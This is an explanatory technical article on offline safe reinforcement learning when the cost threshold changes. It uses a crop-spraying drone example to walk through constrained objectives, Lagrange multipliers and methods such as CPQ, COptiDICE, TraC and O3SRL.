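# Learning safe policies from offline data when the cost threshold varies

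## What is the problem, and what does the cost threshold do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a computer program to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score for how each decision turned out. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and a limit on the total cost. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program must learn from a fixed set of records, without trying anything itself. Most methods need to know the limit before training begins. A line of research that developed around 2023 aims to train a program that still behaves well when its users change the limit afterwards.

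### A drone, a field and a battery

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a crop-spraying drone whose reward is the area it covers and whose cost is the battery power it uses. *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2020) sets up a very similar problem for a simulated camera drone on a grid, and the elements of that problem also apply to the sprayer.

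The *state* is the controller's full input at one moment. It consists mainly of a map of landing zones, target cells and no-fly zones, a record of the cells already covered, the drone's position, and the number of moves left. An *action* is one of five commands (north, east, south, west, land). A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. An *episode* is one flight from take-off to landing, and a *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the step-by-step record of its states, actions, rewards and costs. At step $t$ the drone collects a reward $r_t$, such as the number of newly sprayed cells, and incurs a cost $c_t$, for example one unit of battery in still air and two units against the wind. The total reward $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$ are the sums of these over the flight.

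If the next state depends only on the present state and action (possibly with some chance mixed in), and not on how the drone got there, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. With a cost and a cost threshold κ it becomes a *constrained* Markov decision process, and the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] \; \text{ over all policies } \pi, \text{ while keeping } \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] \le \kappa .$$

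The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the flights the policy might produce. Chemingui and colleagues pose the problem this way, as do Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead multiply each reward and cost by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. This is mathematically convenient, but a discounted total understates the battery drawn late in a flight, so a threshold of 50 no longer corresponds to fifty units of battery.

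### What the limit permits

The constraint limits only the average, so individual flights can exceed κ. Suppose κ is 50, and a policy uses 20 units on half its flights and 80 on the other half. Its average is 50, so it satisfies the constraint even though half its flights go 30 units over. That may be fine if κ is a season's allowance spread over many fields, but if κ is the battery's capacity, half the flights will end in a crash.

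In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) object to limiting only the average cost because a single violation could be catastrophic in some domains. They require $C(\tau) \le \kappa$ for every trajectory the policy can produce. Other methods impose a limit in every state. Researchers still usually limit the average, so "safe" in this literature normally means safe on average.

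Every policy that satisfies a cost limit of 40 also satisfies a limit of 50, so raising the limit κ never lowers the best attainable reward. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of this maximum that can be computed from the logged data. For each κ, it is the highest total reward among the recorded trajectories whose cost is at most κ.

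They also compare that figure with the highest reward among trajectories at or beyond the threshold. If the best flights in the log are cheap ones, the threshold hardly matters, and Liu and colleagues found that ordinary offline methods with no cost constraint could then be both safe and well rewarded. The hard cases are those where the best flights are the expensive ones, because plain reward-seeking then leads over the limit. (They warn that a few lucky trajectories in a noisy log can make a problem look easier than it is.)

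### Critics and the Bellman update

To choose a good action, the drone needs to estimate what will follow. A *critic*, also called a Q-function, predicts the reward or the cost still to come if the drone takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Safe methods often train one critic for reward, $Q_r(s,a)$, and another for cost, $Q_c(s,a)$.

Nobody has to wait for the end of a flight to train a critic. The *Bellman update* uses a simple consistency condition: the cost from here on should equal the cost of this step plus the cost from the next step on. For one recorded move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the training target is

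$$c + \gamma \, Q_c(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the *current policy* would take in the next state. Say the move used 1 unit, the critic predicts 12 more from the next state, and $\gamma = 1$. The target is 13. If the critic's present estimate is 15, training nudges it down towards 13. The reward critic learns in the same way, with $r$ in place of $c$. In an *actor-critic* method these updates alternate with updates to the policy, which shift it towards actions that the critics rate well.

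The target includes a prediction by the critic, so information spreads efficiently from late steps back to early ones when the predictions are decent, but errors spread when they are bad.

### A price on cost

The critics supply two numbers, and the policy has to trade one against the other. The standard device is a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a non-negative weight that turns the constrained problem into

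$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - \kappa \big).$$

In the drone's case, $\lambda$ is the number of sprayed cells that one unit of battery is worth. Suppose a detour covers 3 more cells and uses 4 more units of battery. At $\lambda = 0.5$ its net value is $3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ cell, so the drone should take it. At $\lambda = 1$ its net value is $3 - 1 \times 4 = -1$ cell, so the drone should skip it.

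Training raises $\lambda$, the weight on cost, when the estimated average cost is above κ, which pushes the policy to incur less cost. It lowers $\lambda$ when the estimate is below κ, but never below zero. In the plain form of the method, κ is not an input to the policy. It affects behaviour only through $\lambda$, which settles at a value suited to the single κ used in training.

### What "offline" takes away

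Theile and colleagues trained their drone through *online* learning, by trial and error over as many as 10,000 simulated flights, with a penalty whenever it ran out of moves before landing. A farmer training a real drone this way would have to pay for the crashes. The objection is stronger in medicine, where Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out treating patients with a partly trained policy.

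Offline learning instead starts from a log, such as a record of flights by several human pilots. The policy that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*, and it often combines the policies of several people or programs. The learner gets no more flights until training ends.

Levine and colleagues describe the remaining problem as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the pilots, the drone must at some point do something they did not, and the log has no record of what would have happened. States and actions that are rare or absent in the log are *out-of-distribution*, and predictions about them are unreliable.

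Suppose no pilot ever turned east at the line of trees along one edge of the field. A neural network returns a number for any input, so the reward critic still assigns a value to turning east there, and nothing in the data corrects it. If that value is far too high, the policy, which is trained to favour highly rated actions, learns to turn east at the trees. The Bellman target for the cell before the trees then uses the inflated value, which in turn raises the estimate for the cell before that one. An online learner would fly east, collect nothing, and revise the estimate, but an offline learner never makes the flight, so the error stays and grows.

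Errors in the value estimates do more harm than ordinary inaccuracy because the policy seeks actions with high estimated values. Overestimates and underestimates may be equally common, but the policy settles on actions whose values are overestimated. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the states in the Bellman update all come from the log, so only the actions can be out-of-distribution during training. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the finished policy flies somewhere the pilots never went.

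*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that common stabilising tricks from online learning, such as using a second critic to check the first, reduce the overestimation only slightly. More data of the same kind does not generally fix it either. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a standard actor-critic method learned to control a simulated running robot from logged data alone. Its real performance improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets generally did not prevent this.

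With a cost critic the danger runs the other way, since the policy drifts towards actions whose predicted cost is falsely *low*. Liu and colleagues add a further difficulty. A reward critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic has to be right in absolute terms, because training compares its estimate with κ. If it reads 5 units low, a policy that truly averages 55 looks as if it averages 50, and $\lambda$ stops rising too soon. If it reads 5 units high, the drone goes home with charge to spare. (The contrast is a bit too neat, since out-of-distribution errors in the reward critic are *not* the same everywhere. The point about cost stands.)

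### Copying the log instead

*Behaviour cloning* avoids critics altogether. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to imitate the logged action in each state, so it never has to rate an untried action. But a plain clone reproduces the pilots' costs along with their skill, and κ plays no part in its training. Bai and colleagues note that the obvious remedy, copying mainly the low-cost trajectories, leaves less data and often produces an overcautious policy.

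Cloning also runs into unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues give the classic result for a flight of $H$ steps, in the favorable case where the log shows the best action in every recorded state. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could also fly its own policy and ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With $H = 100$ and a 1% error rate, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constants. In the worst case, one wrong turn takes the drone somewhere the pilots never flew, where the 1% error rate no longer applies, and the drone makes further mistakes.

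### Why anyone would change κ

Researchers give reasons from several fields for letting the cost threshold vary. Chemingui and colleagues mention crop management, where rules on water and nitrogen change over time, and decision-makers who want to compare several thresholds quickly before choosing one. Lin and colleagues point out that each advertiser sets its own budget, and the system has to allocate display channels within it. For driving, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast an empty highway with a crowded city, and Guo and colleagues cite changing speed limits.

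Most of these examples only illustrate why the problem matters, though Lin and colleagues tested their method on a real advertising application as well as in simulation. κ limits a total, which suits a battery or an advertising budget because both run down with use. But a speed limit applies at every moment, so someone must decide how to turn it into a total, perhaps seconds spent speeding, before κ can be used.

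A crude approach is to train a separate policy for each threshold, but Lin and colleagues see no good way to choose the spacing between thresholds. Covering 25 to 75 units in steps of one requires 51 policies. Steps of ten require only six, but a drone with 54 units then has to use the policy for 45, leaving nine units unused.

The alternative is a *threshold-conditioned policy*, $\pi(a \mid s, \kappa)$, which takes both the state and the threshold as inputs. Yao and colleagues formalize the goal as earning as much reward as possible while keeping average cost within κ, for every κ in a chosen range. Liu and colleagues set that range from the lowest to the highest trajectory cost in the log. Following a new threshold without further training is called *zero-shot adaptation*.

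### A new limit per flight, or a limit that moves

The threshold can vary in two ways, as Guo and colleagues note. It may be set for each episode and then stay fixed, as when the drone's battery holds 50 units today and 35 tomorrow. Or it may change during an episode, as when an operator asks the drone to keep an extra ten units in reserve.

A single quantity handles both. The *remaining budget* is the threshold minus the cost already incurred in the current episode. Writing it $b_t$, with $b_1 = \kappa$, the rule is

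$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t ,$$

that is, the next budget equals the present budget minus the cost just incurred. A drone that starts with 50 units and makes twenty moves in still air has 30 left. Ten more such moves would leave 20, but ten moves into a headwind leave 10. If the policy's only information about power is that κ was 50 at take-off, it will behave identically in both cases. A policy that takes $b_t$ as input can turn for home earlier in the wind. A cut of ten units by the operator simply lowers $b_t$ by ten.

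Theile and colleagues' drone already worked like this in 2020. They drew its starting budget at random between 25 and 75 moves, subtracted one at every step, and fed the remainder into the network along with the map, so that one policy covered the whole range. But the drone had thousands of practice flights to learn what each budget allowed. When there is only a log, the budgets have to come from the data. Guo and colleagues give each recorded trajectory a starting budget equal to the total cost it went on to incur. A flight that used 62 units becomes an example of how to fly with a budget of 62, and its budget reaches zero exactly at the end, even if the pilot had a different budget in mind.

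Choosing actions based on the remaining budget also doesn't quite fit a limit on the average. Under an average limit, a flight that has gone over budget need not cut back, because another flight can offset the excess by staying under. A policy that responds to $b_t$ can apply the limit to each flight separately, which is closer to what Lin and colleagues ask for, though the extra input alone doesn't guarantee anything. If the operator cuts the budget by more than what is left, $b_t$ drops below zero. No policy can then meet the new limit, and the drone can only keep the excess small.

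## How do methods built for one threshold keep to it using only logged data?

### Discarding the expensive trajectories

The simplest method, BC-Safe, uses κ before any training starts. It deletes every logged trajectory that cost more than κ and trains an ordinary behaviour clone on what remains:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{\tau:\, C(\tau)\le\kappa} \; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With the threshold κ at 50, filtering deletes the whole of a flight that used 62 units, including any stretch the pilot flew well. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) object in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the deleted trajectories tend to contain the high-reward moves. A better learner would combine good pieces from flights within the threshold and flights over it.

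The filter doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) ran BC-Safe with κ = 5 on eight simulated robot tasks. Its average cost exceeded the limit on seven of them and was more than four times the limit on two, although every trajectory it imitated was within the limit. The clone's errors probably compounded, as described earlier, and the strict κ probably made this worse by leaving few trajectories to copy.

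### A cost critic and a multiplier

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag keep the whole log. Each takes an existing offline method that maximises reward while staying close to the behaviour policy, and adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. BCQ trains a model that proposes actions like those in the log and allows only small changes to its proposals. BEAR penalises a measured distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones. Xu and colleagues write the shared problem as

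$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)] \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \xi ,$$

where $s$ comes from the log, $a$ comes from the policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\xi$ is the permitted distance from it.

Training repeats a short loop. Bellman updates improve both critics. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. Finally the multiplier moves:

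$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - \kappa)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the average cost according to the critic and $\eta$ is a small step size. This last line is the only place where κ enters.

The update has an awkward delay. While $\hat C$ is above κ, $\lambda$ keeps growing, and it is at its largest just when the cost gets back down to the limit. The policy then cuts cost too far, $\lambda$ drains away, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as what control engineers call integral control, a correction based on the accumulated error. They added a term for the present error (proportional) and one for its rate of change (derivative). With $e_k = \hat C_k - \kappa$ at update $k$, the multiplier is

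$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released DSRL, a suite of 38 simulated tasks with logged data, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, along with versions of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag that use this rule. These versions set the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ to 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001. Suppose κ is 50 and the first three estimates are 52, 56 and 60. The errors are 2, 6 and 10, so $\lambda = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.003 \times 18 + 0.001 \times 4 = 1.058$. If the next estimate is exactly 50, the proportional term becomes zero and $\lambda$ drops to about 0.04, a drop the old rule would not produce.

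Stooke and colleagues wanted to prevent violations during online training. Offline training doesn't run the policy in the environment, so swings in $\lambda$ cause no violations during training, but the final policy can still depend on where in a swing training stops.

Even with steadier updates, the cost limit can conflict with the constraint to stay close to the behaviour policy. If half the log comes from reckless pilots, staying close means copying some reckless actions, which may push the cost above κ. Xu and colleagues saw this conflict in BEAR-Lag, which had one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the behaviour policy. The multipliers rose in turn, each when its own constraint was violated, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged.

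The formula also averages $Q_c$ over all the states in the log, most of which come partway through a flight, while the limit applies to the whole flight. A drone that uses one unit of battery on each of 60 moves has 60 units still to use at take-off, 59 after one move, and 1 before the last. The average is 30.5, so the formula accepts a policy that costs 60 when the limit is 50. This matters less in the tasks Xu and colleagues used, where a robot incurs cost at every step of a long run and the discounted future cost stays roughly the same throughout. For a battery that runs down, an implementation has to rescale κ or check the cost from the start of the flight.

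### Why the cost estimate must be right in absolute terms

Suppose the limit κ is 17. If a policy's true average cost is 20 but the critic's estimate is 16, the policy passes the test even though it exceeds the limit.

Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, as *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) also notes, but the constraint depends on the numerical value of the cost estimate.

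A constant error in the cost critic doesn't change how the policy ranks actions at a fixed $\lambda$, because subtracting 4 from every $Q_c$ raises every value of $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ equally. The error matters in the multiplier update, which compares the estimated cost with κ. If κ is 17 and the critic is 4 units too low, $\lambda$ stops rising once the estimate reaches 17, when the true cost is 21, so the method in effect enforces a limit of 21. If the critic were 4 units too high, the effective limit would be 13. A PID rule cannot correct this, since it only brings the estimate to κ more smoothly.

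Errors in cost estimates can cause violations even if they average out to zero. If two high-reward policies both have a true cost of 20, which is over the threshold, but their estimates are 24 and 16, training rejects the first and may keep the second. The more policies the optimiser can choose from, the more likely it is to find one whose estimated cost is within the threshold but whose true cost is not.

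The same error matters more when κ is small. An error of 4 units is 5% of a limit of 80 but 80% of a limit of 5. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the erratic behaviour of critic-based methods on DSRL to biased cost estimates, which make the penalty negligible when they are too low and the policy overly conservative when they are too high.

### CPQ: counting unfamiliar actions as unsafe

If some error is unavoidable, a designer can try to keep it on the safe side. Xu and colleagues' constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) does this by deliberately overstating the cost of out-of-distribution actions.

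CPQ first trains a separate network to compress and reconstruct the logged actions. It treats a new action as out-of-distribution if the action's compressed code lies too far from the usual range. The cost critic learns from ordinary Bellman updates, but its training objective includes an extra term that raises the predicted costs of out-of-distribution actions until they average $1.5\kappa$. With κ at 50, the untried turn at the trees would get a predicted cost of around 75.

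The reward critic then learns from the target

$$r + \gamma \, \mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\big]\, Q_r(s',a'),$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A predicted cost of 75 fails the test, so no imagined reward beyond the trees flows back to earlier states. Finally, the policy maximises $\mathbb{1}[Q_c(s,a) \le \kappa]\,Q_r(s,a)$, which applies the same test to its present choice. κ therefore enters CPQ three times, as the level to which it raises unfamiliar costs and as the cut-off in both later steps.

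CPQ has no multiplier on cost. Xu and colleagues tried using the distorted cost critic in the usual $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, but it worked badly because the inflated costs also raised the cost estimates of ordinary actions near the edge of the data. They train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, but keep a single cost critic because taking the lower of two cost estimates would encourage underestimating cost.

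The cut-off is crude because an action with a predicted cost of 49 keeps all its future reward, while one with a predicted cost of 51 loses all of it. A value of zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. The test also compares the future cost with the full κ, ignoring what the drone has already used. A drone that has used 45 of its 50 units and needs another 20 still passes, because 20 is below 50.

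Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost and logs drawn half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while meeting the limit. It sometimes stayed well below the limit because the detector had wrongly flagged familiar actions. Its results were much less consistent on the wider range of tasks in DSRL, where its cost was more than 12 times the limit on one task and it did almost nothing on the driving tasks.

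### COptiDICE: reweighting the log

Lee and colleagues developed COptiDICE partly because training a policy, its critics and a multiplier against one another is unstable. COptiDICE instead estimates how often the best permitted policy would take each action in each state. If $d(s,a)$ is that frequency and $d^D(s,a)$ is the frequency in the log, the ratio $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ is a weight for each logged action.

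Suppose a log holds 100 flights that all reach the same fork. Fifty go left, covering 10 cells for 60 units of battery, and fifty go right, covering 6 cells for 20 units. The average cost is 40. If κ is 30, the best policy goes left a quarter of the time, since $0.25 \times 60 + 0.75 \times 20 = 30$. The left-hand flights therefore get a weight of 0.5 and the right-hand flights a weight of 1.5, and the weighted average reward is 7 cells.

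Real problems have many connected forks, and a policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. COptiDICE includes this balance as a constraint on the weights. It then solves

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[w\,r - \alpha f(w)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[w\,c] \le \bar\kappa .$$

Here $f$ penalises departures from the logged data, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar\kappa$ is the threshold as an average per step. For example, a threshold of 50 over 100 steps becomes 0.5.

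For a given multiplier $\lambda$ the best weights have a formula, $w = \max\big(0, (f')^{-1}(e/\alpha)\big)$, where

$$e = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s)$$

and $\nu$ is a learned value for each state. Moves that lead somewhere better than expected, after paying for their cost, get more weight. The multiplier rises when the reweighted cost exceeds $\bar\kappa$. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the derivation for the version without a cost limit, and shows why it can work with multipliers at all: the problem is convex, so under a mild condition solving for the multipliers gives the same answer as solving for the weights directly. The last step is behaviour cloning with each logged action counted $w$ times.

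The plain version of this method often exceeded the cost limit because a finite log gives an imperfect cost estimate. COptiDICE therefore replaces the estimate with an upper bound. A second optimisation computes this bound by reweighting the logged transitions to maximise the estimated cost, while staying within a set distance $\epsilon$ of the original data, and COptiDICE uses the bound to adjust $\lambda$. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a more cautious policy.

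Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small, randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1 per step. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, the plain version and all the other methods violated the limit severely, while the version with the upper bound generally met it. With very little data, meeting the limit reduced that version's reward.

The approach did worse on DSRL, where COptiDICE's average cost was more than 2.5 times the limit in each of the three groups of tasks. This may be partly because the upper bound takes the weights as given, so it doesn't cover errors in the weights or in the final cloning step.

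### TraC: learning from the bad trajectories as well

More recent methods are designed to rely less on a cost estimate or to balance cost against reward more stably. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2024) builds on the filter in BC-Safe but keeps the trajectories that the filter would delete. Its method, TraC, uses κ once, to split the log into safe and unsafe trajectories. It then treats the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable examples, and the safe ones with the lowest rewards, along with all the unsafe ones, as undesirable examples.

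TraC first trains a clone $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the whole log. It then scores a trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is than the clone to take the same actions:

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

A standard classification loss turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training adjusts the policy to raise this probability for good trajectories and lower it for bad ones. Once a bad trajectory's score is low, the loss pushes it down less and less. Otherwise, training could keep driving the policy's probability of taking that trajectory's actions towards zero indefinitely.

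TraC doesn't predict costs, so it has no cost critic that could be biased. On DSRL, its average cost was within the limit in all three groups of tasks, and it earned more reward than BC-Safe in each. Without the initial clone, average cost on eight robot tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the limit, and average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 (on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest rewards seen for the task).

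This labeling loses detail. Flights that used 51 and 200 units are labeled equally undesirable, and the label applies to the whole flight, including its sensible moves.

### DRCORL: a better model of the log

DRCORL, the method in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), keeps the critics and the multiplier but changes how the policy stays close to the data. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 under the title *Don't Trade Off Safety*. DRCORL trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples in small steps, to reproduce the logged actions. Such a model can represent a log in which some pilots turn left at the trees and others turn right. The model is slow to run, so DRCORL uses it only in training, to pull a simpler and faster policy towards actions the log supports.

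DRCORL also handles the conflict between reward and cost at each training step. It computes a direction $g_r$ that improves reward and a direction $g_c$ that also applies the penalty $\lambda(V_c - \kappa)$, where $V_c$ is the estimated total cost. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, it averages them. Otherwise, it removes the part of each that opposes the other before averaging. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1, 1)$, the corrected directions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, makes some progress on both objectives. Slack bounds determine whether a step pursues reward, combines the two directions or reduces cost.

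Guo and colleagues report that DRCORL consistently meets cost limits with one set of training settings. They also prove a bound on how far a policy's cost can exceed the behaviour policy's when the two policies are close, but the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a divergence of 0.02 between the policies, it allows an excess of about 2,000 even if one of its terms is zero, while the largest possible discounted total cost is 100. The bound is also relative to the behaviour policy's cost, which may itself be above κ.

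### O3SRL: choosing the multiplier by trial

O3SRL, from Chemingui and colleagues, folds κ into the reward. It relabels each logged move with

$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

and hands the relabelled log to an ordinary offline learner. The term $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ is an allowance per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and κ = 50 it is 0.5, so at $\lambda = 2$ a move that uses 1 unit loses 1 cell's worth of reward, and a move that uses nothing gains the same amount.

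O3SRL sets $\lambda$ with an online optimisation algorithm called EXP3. "Online" means that the algorithm updates its choice round by round, but the drone still makes no new flights. EXP3 picks at random from a short list of multipliers and raises the probability of those that give the learner the *lowest* value. If the policy exceeds the cost threshold, large multipliers reduce its value most, so they become more likely. If the policy stays below the threshold, the relabelling adds a bonus to its reward unless $\lambda = 0$, so $\lambda = 0$ gives the lowest value. The usual update also moves $\lambda$ in these directions.

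This avoids a separate procedure for estimating the policy's cost in every round, which Chemingui and colleagues regard as a major source of instability. EXP3 still requires an estimate of the value of the relabelled rewards, which can be wrong. Their convergence proof is for an algorithm that lets the learner finish training before each change to $\lambda$ and averages all the policies. The version they tested changes $\lambda$ after every 10 training updates and keeps only the last policy.

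With five multipliers to choose from and κ = 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on all eight robot tasks. On the six tasks where Chemingui and colleagues varied the number of multipliers, two were enough to keep costs near zero, though reward was somewhat lower. At least one training run exceeded the limit even though the average met it. On DroneRun, the mean cost over three runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit.

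Chemingui and colleagues then raised the cost limit κ to 20 and 40 on four of the tasks. On BallCircle, where a rolling robot follows a circle inside a safe zone, reward rose from 0.62 to 0.69 and then 0.76, and average cost stayed within each limit. On DroneRun, reward rose from 0.32 to 0.38 at the first new limit and stayed there at the second, where average cost was less than half the limit. Each new limit required retraining because κ is part of the rewards the policy learns from.

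## Why does a policy trained for one threshold fail at another?

Suppose a farm trains its drone for one cost limit, then changes the limit without retraining. The drone flies exactly as before, because the limit κ isn't one of the policy's inputs. It therefore exceeds a tighter limit, while under a looser one it complies but earns less reward than it could.

### One drone, three speeds

Let the cost now be the number of seconds per flight that the drone spends above a safe speed, and suppose it can fly in three ways:

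| Behaviour | Reward (cells sprayed) | Cost (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 5 |
| Medium | 70 | 20 |
| Fast | 90 | 60 |

The farm trains its policy for κ = 20, where the best policy is to fly at medium speed every time. If the limit drops to 10, that policy's cost is twice the limit. The best policy is then to fly at medium speed on a third of flights and slowly on the rest. On average, this has a cost of $\frac13 \times 20 + \frac23 \times 5 = 10$ and sprays 50 cells. If the limit rises to 60, the drone could fly fast every time and spray 90 cells, but the old policy still sprays 70.

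The lost reward is much harder to notice than the speeding. Cost records from a few flights can show that a drone is over its limit. But the records of a drone that gives up 20 cells per flight show no problem, so the farm would learn of the loss only by comparing the drone's policy with one trained for a threshold of 60.

Neither failure is certain, because the outcome depends on the policy's actual cost, not on the threshold used in training. When Liu and colleagues used BC-Safe to train a policy for κ = 10 on DroneCircle, a simulated robot task, its average cost was 5.6, so it would also have met a limit of 6.

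### The multiplier is a price, and the price depends on κ

For a given $\lambda$, training looks for the behaviour with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Slow flight scores $40 - 5\lambda$, medium $70 - 20\lambda$ and fast $90 - 60\lambda$. Medium beats fast when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, and it beats slow when $\lambda$ is below 2. Training for κ = 20 can therefore stop at any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2 and give the same policy. Other limits need other multipliers:

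| κ | Best policy | Average reward | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one third medium, two thirds slow | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | always medium | 70 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 40 | half medium, half fast | 80 | 0.5 |
| 60 | always fast | 90 | 0 to 0.5 |

The multiplier is the extra reward that one more unit of cost would allow. Between κ = 5 and κ = 20, each extra second adds 2 cells, between 20 and 60 it adds half a cell, and above 60 it adds nothing. *Learning-Assisted Algorithm Unrolling for Online Optimization with Budget Constraints* (2022) also describes the multiplier as a resource price. It adds that decisions under a budget would be very easy if one knew the best multiplier at the start, but that finding it requires knowing the budget.

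*Next Best Action* (2026) uses offline reinforcement learning to decide which groups of riders should receive coupons, and its price curve is similar. The best policy is highly selective at the historical coupon rate, but with no budget limit it gives coupons to riders at every stage of the customer lifecycle. The fitted returns flatten as spending grows, so the price falls as the budget increases. A policy trained at the historical rate would keep withholding coupons after the budget rose.

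At κ = 10 even the right multiplier isn't quite enough. Slow and medium flight both score 30 when $\lambda = 2$, so the multiplier doesn't determine how often to choose each. A limit of 15 has the same multiplier and needs medium flight two thirds of the time. If $\lambda$ is slightly below 2 the drone always flies at medium speed, and if it is slightly above 2 the drone always flies slowly. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (2019) notes that the best solution to such a problem may have to randomise, and that a method restricted to deterministic policies can oscillate around it. (With hundreds of possible speeds instead of three, the jumps would be small.)

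### Why nobody can just reset the multiplier

Once training ends, the farm deploys only the policy network. The multiplier has already done its work by shaping the network's weights.

Keeping the critics and raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 wouldn't fully fix the policy either. The cost critic predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the old policy, so its predictions are based on medium flight for the rest of the trip. In CPQ the dependence on the threshold is more direct, because κ also sets the cut-off in the reward critic's training target.

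Varying κ during training creates a different problem. Liu and colleagues argue that it can make the multiplier unstable and cause learning to diverge, so the threshold has to stay fixed. If the drone's training alternated between κ = 10 and κ = 60 with a single multiplier, the updates would push $\lambda$ up towards 2 and then back down below 0.5. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents whose actions are pieces of text and keeps a separate multiplier for each budget. Each multiplier rises when the share of episodes that exceed its budget is above a set tolerance and falls when that share is below it.

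### When the threshold hardly matters

Liu and colleagues' comparison of the best logged rewards on either side of the limit gives a measure of how much the limit matters. For a log $\mathcal{D}$, they call the two maxima the *Pareto frontier* and the *inverse Pareto frontier*:

$$\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{D},\; C(\tau) \le \kappa} R(\tau), \qquad \mathrm{IPF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{D},\; C(\tau) \ge \kappa} R(\tau).$$

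The log is *ε-reducible* at κ if $\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) = \mathrm{IPF}(\kappa) + \varepsilon$. The name refers to reducing the problem to ordinary offline learning with no cost limit. This reduction is easier when ε is large.

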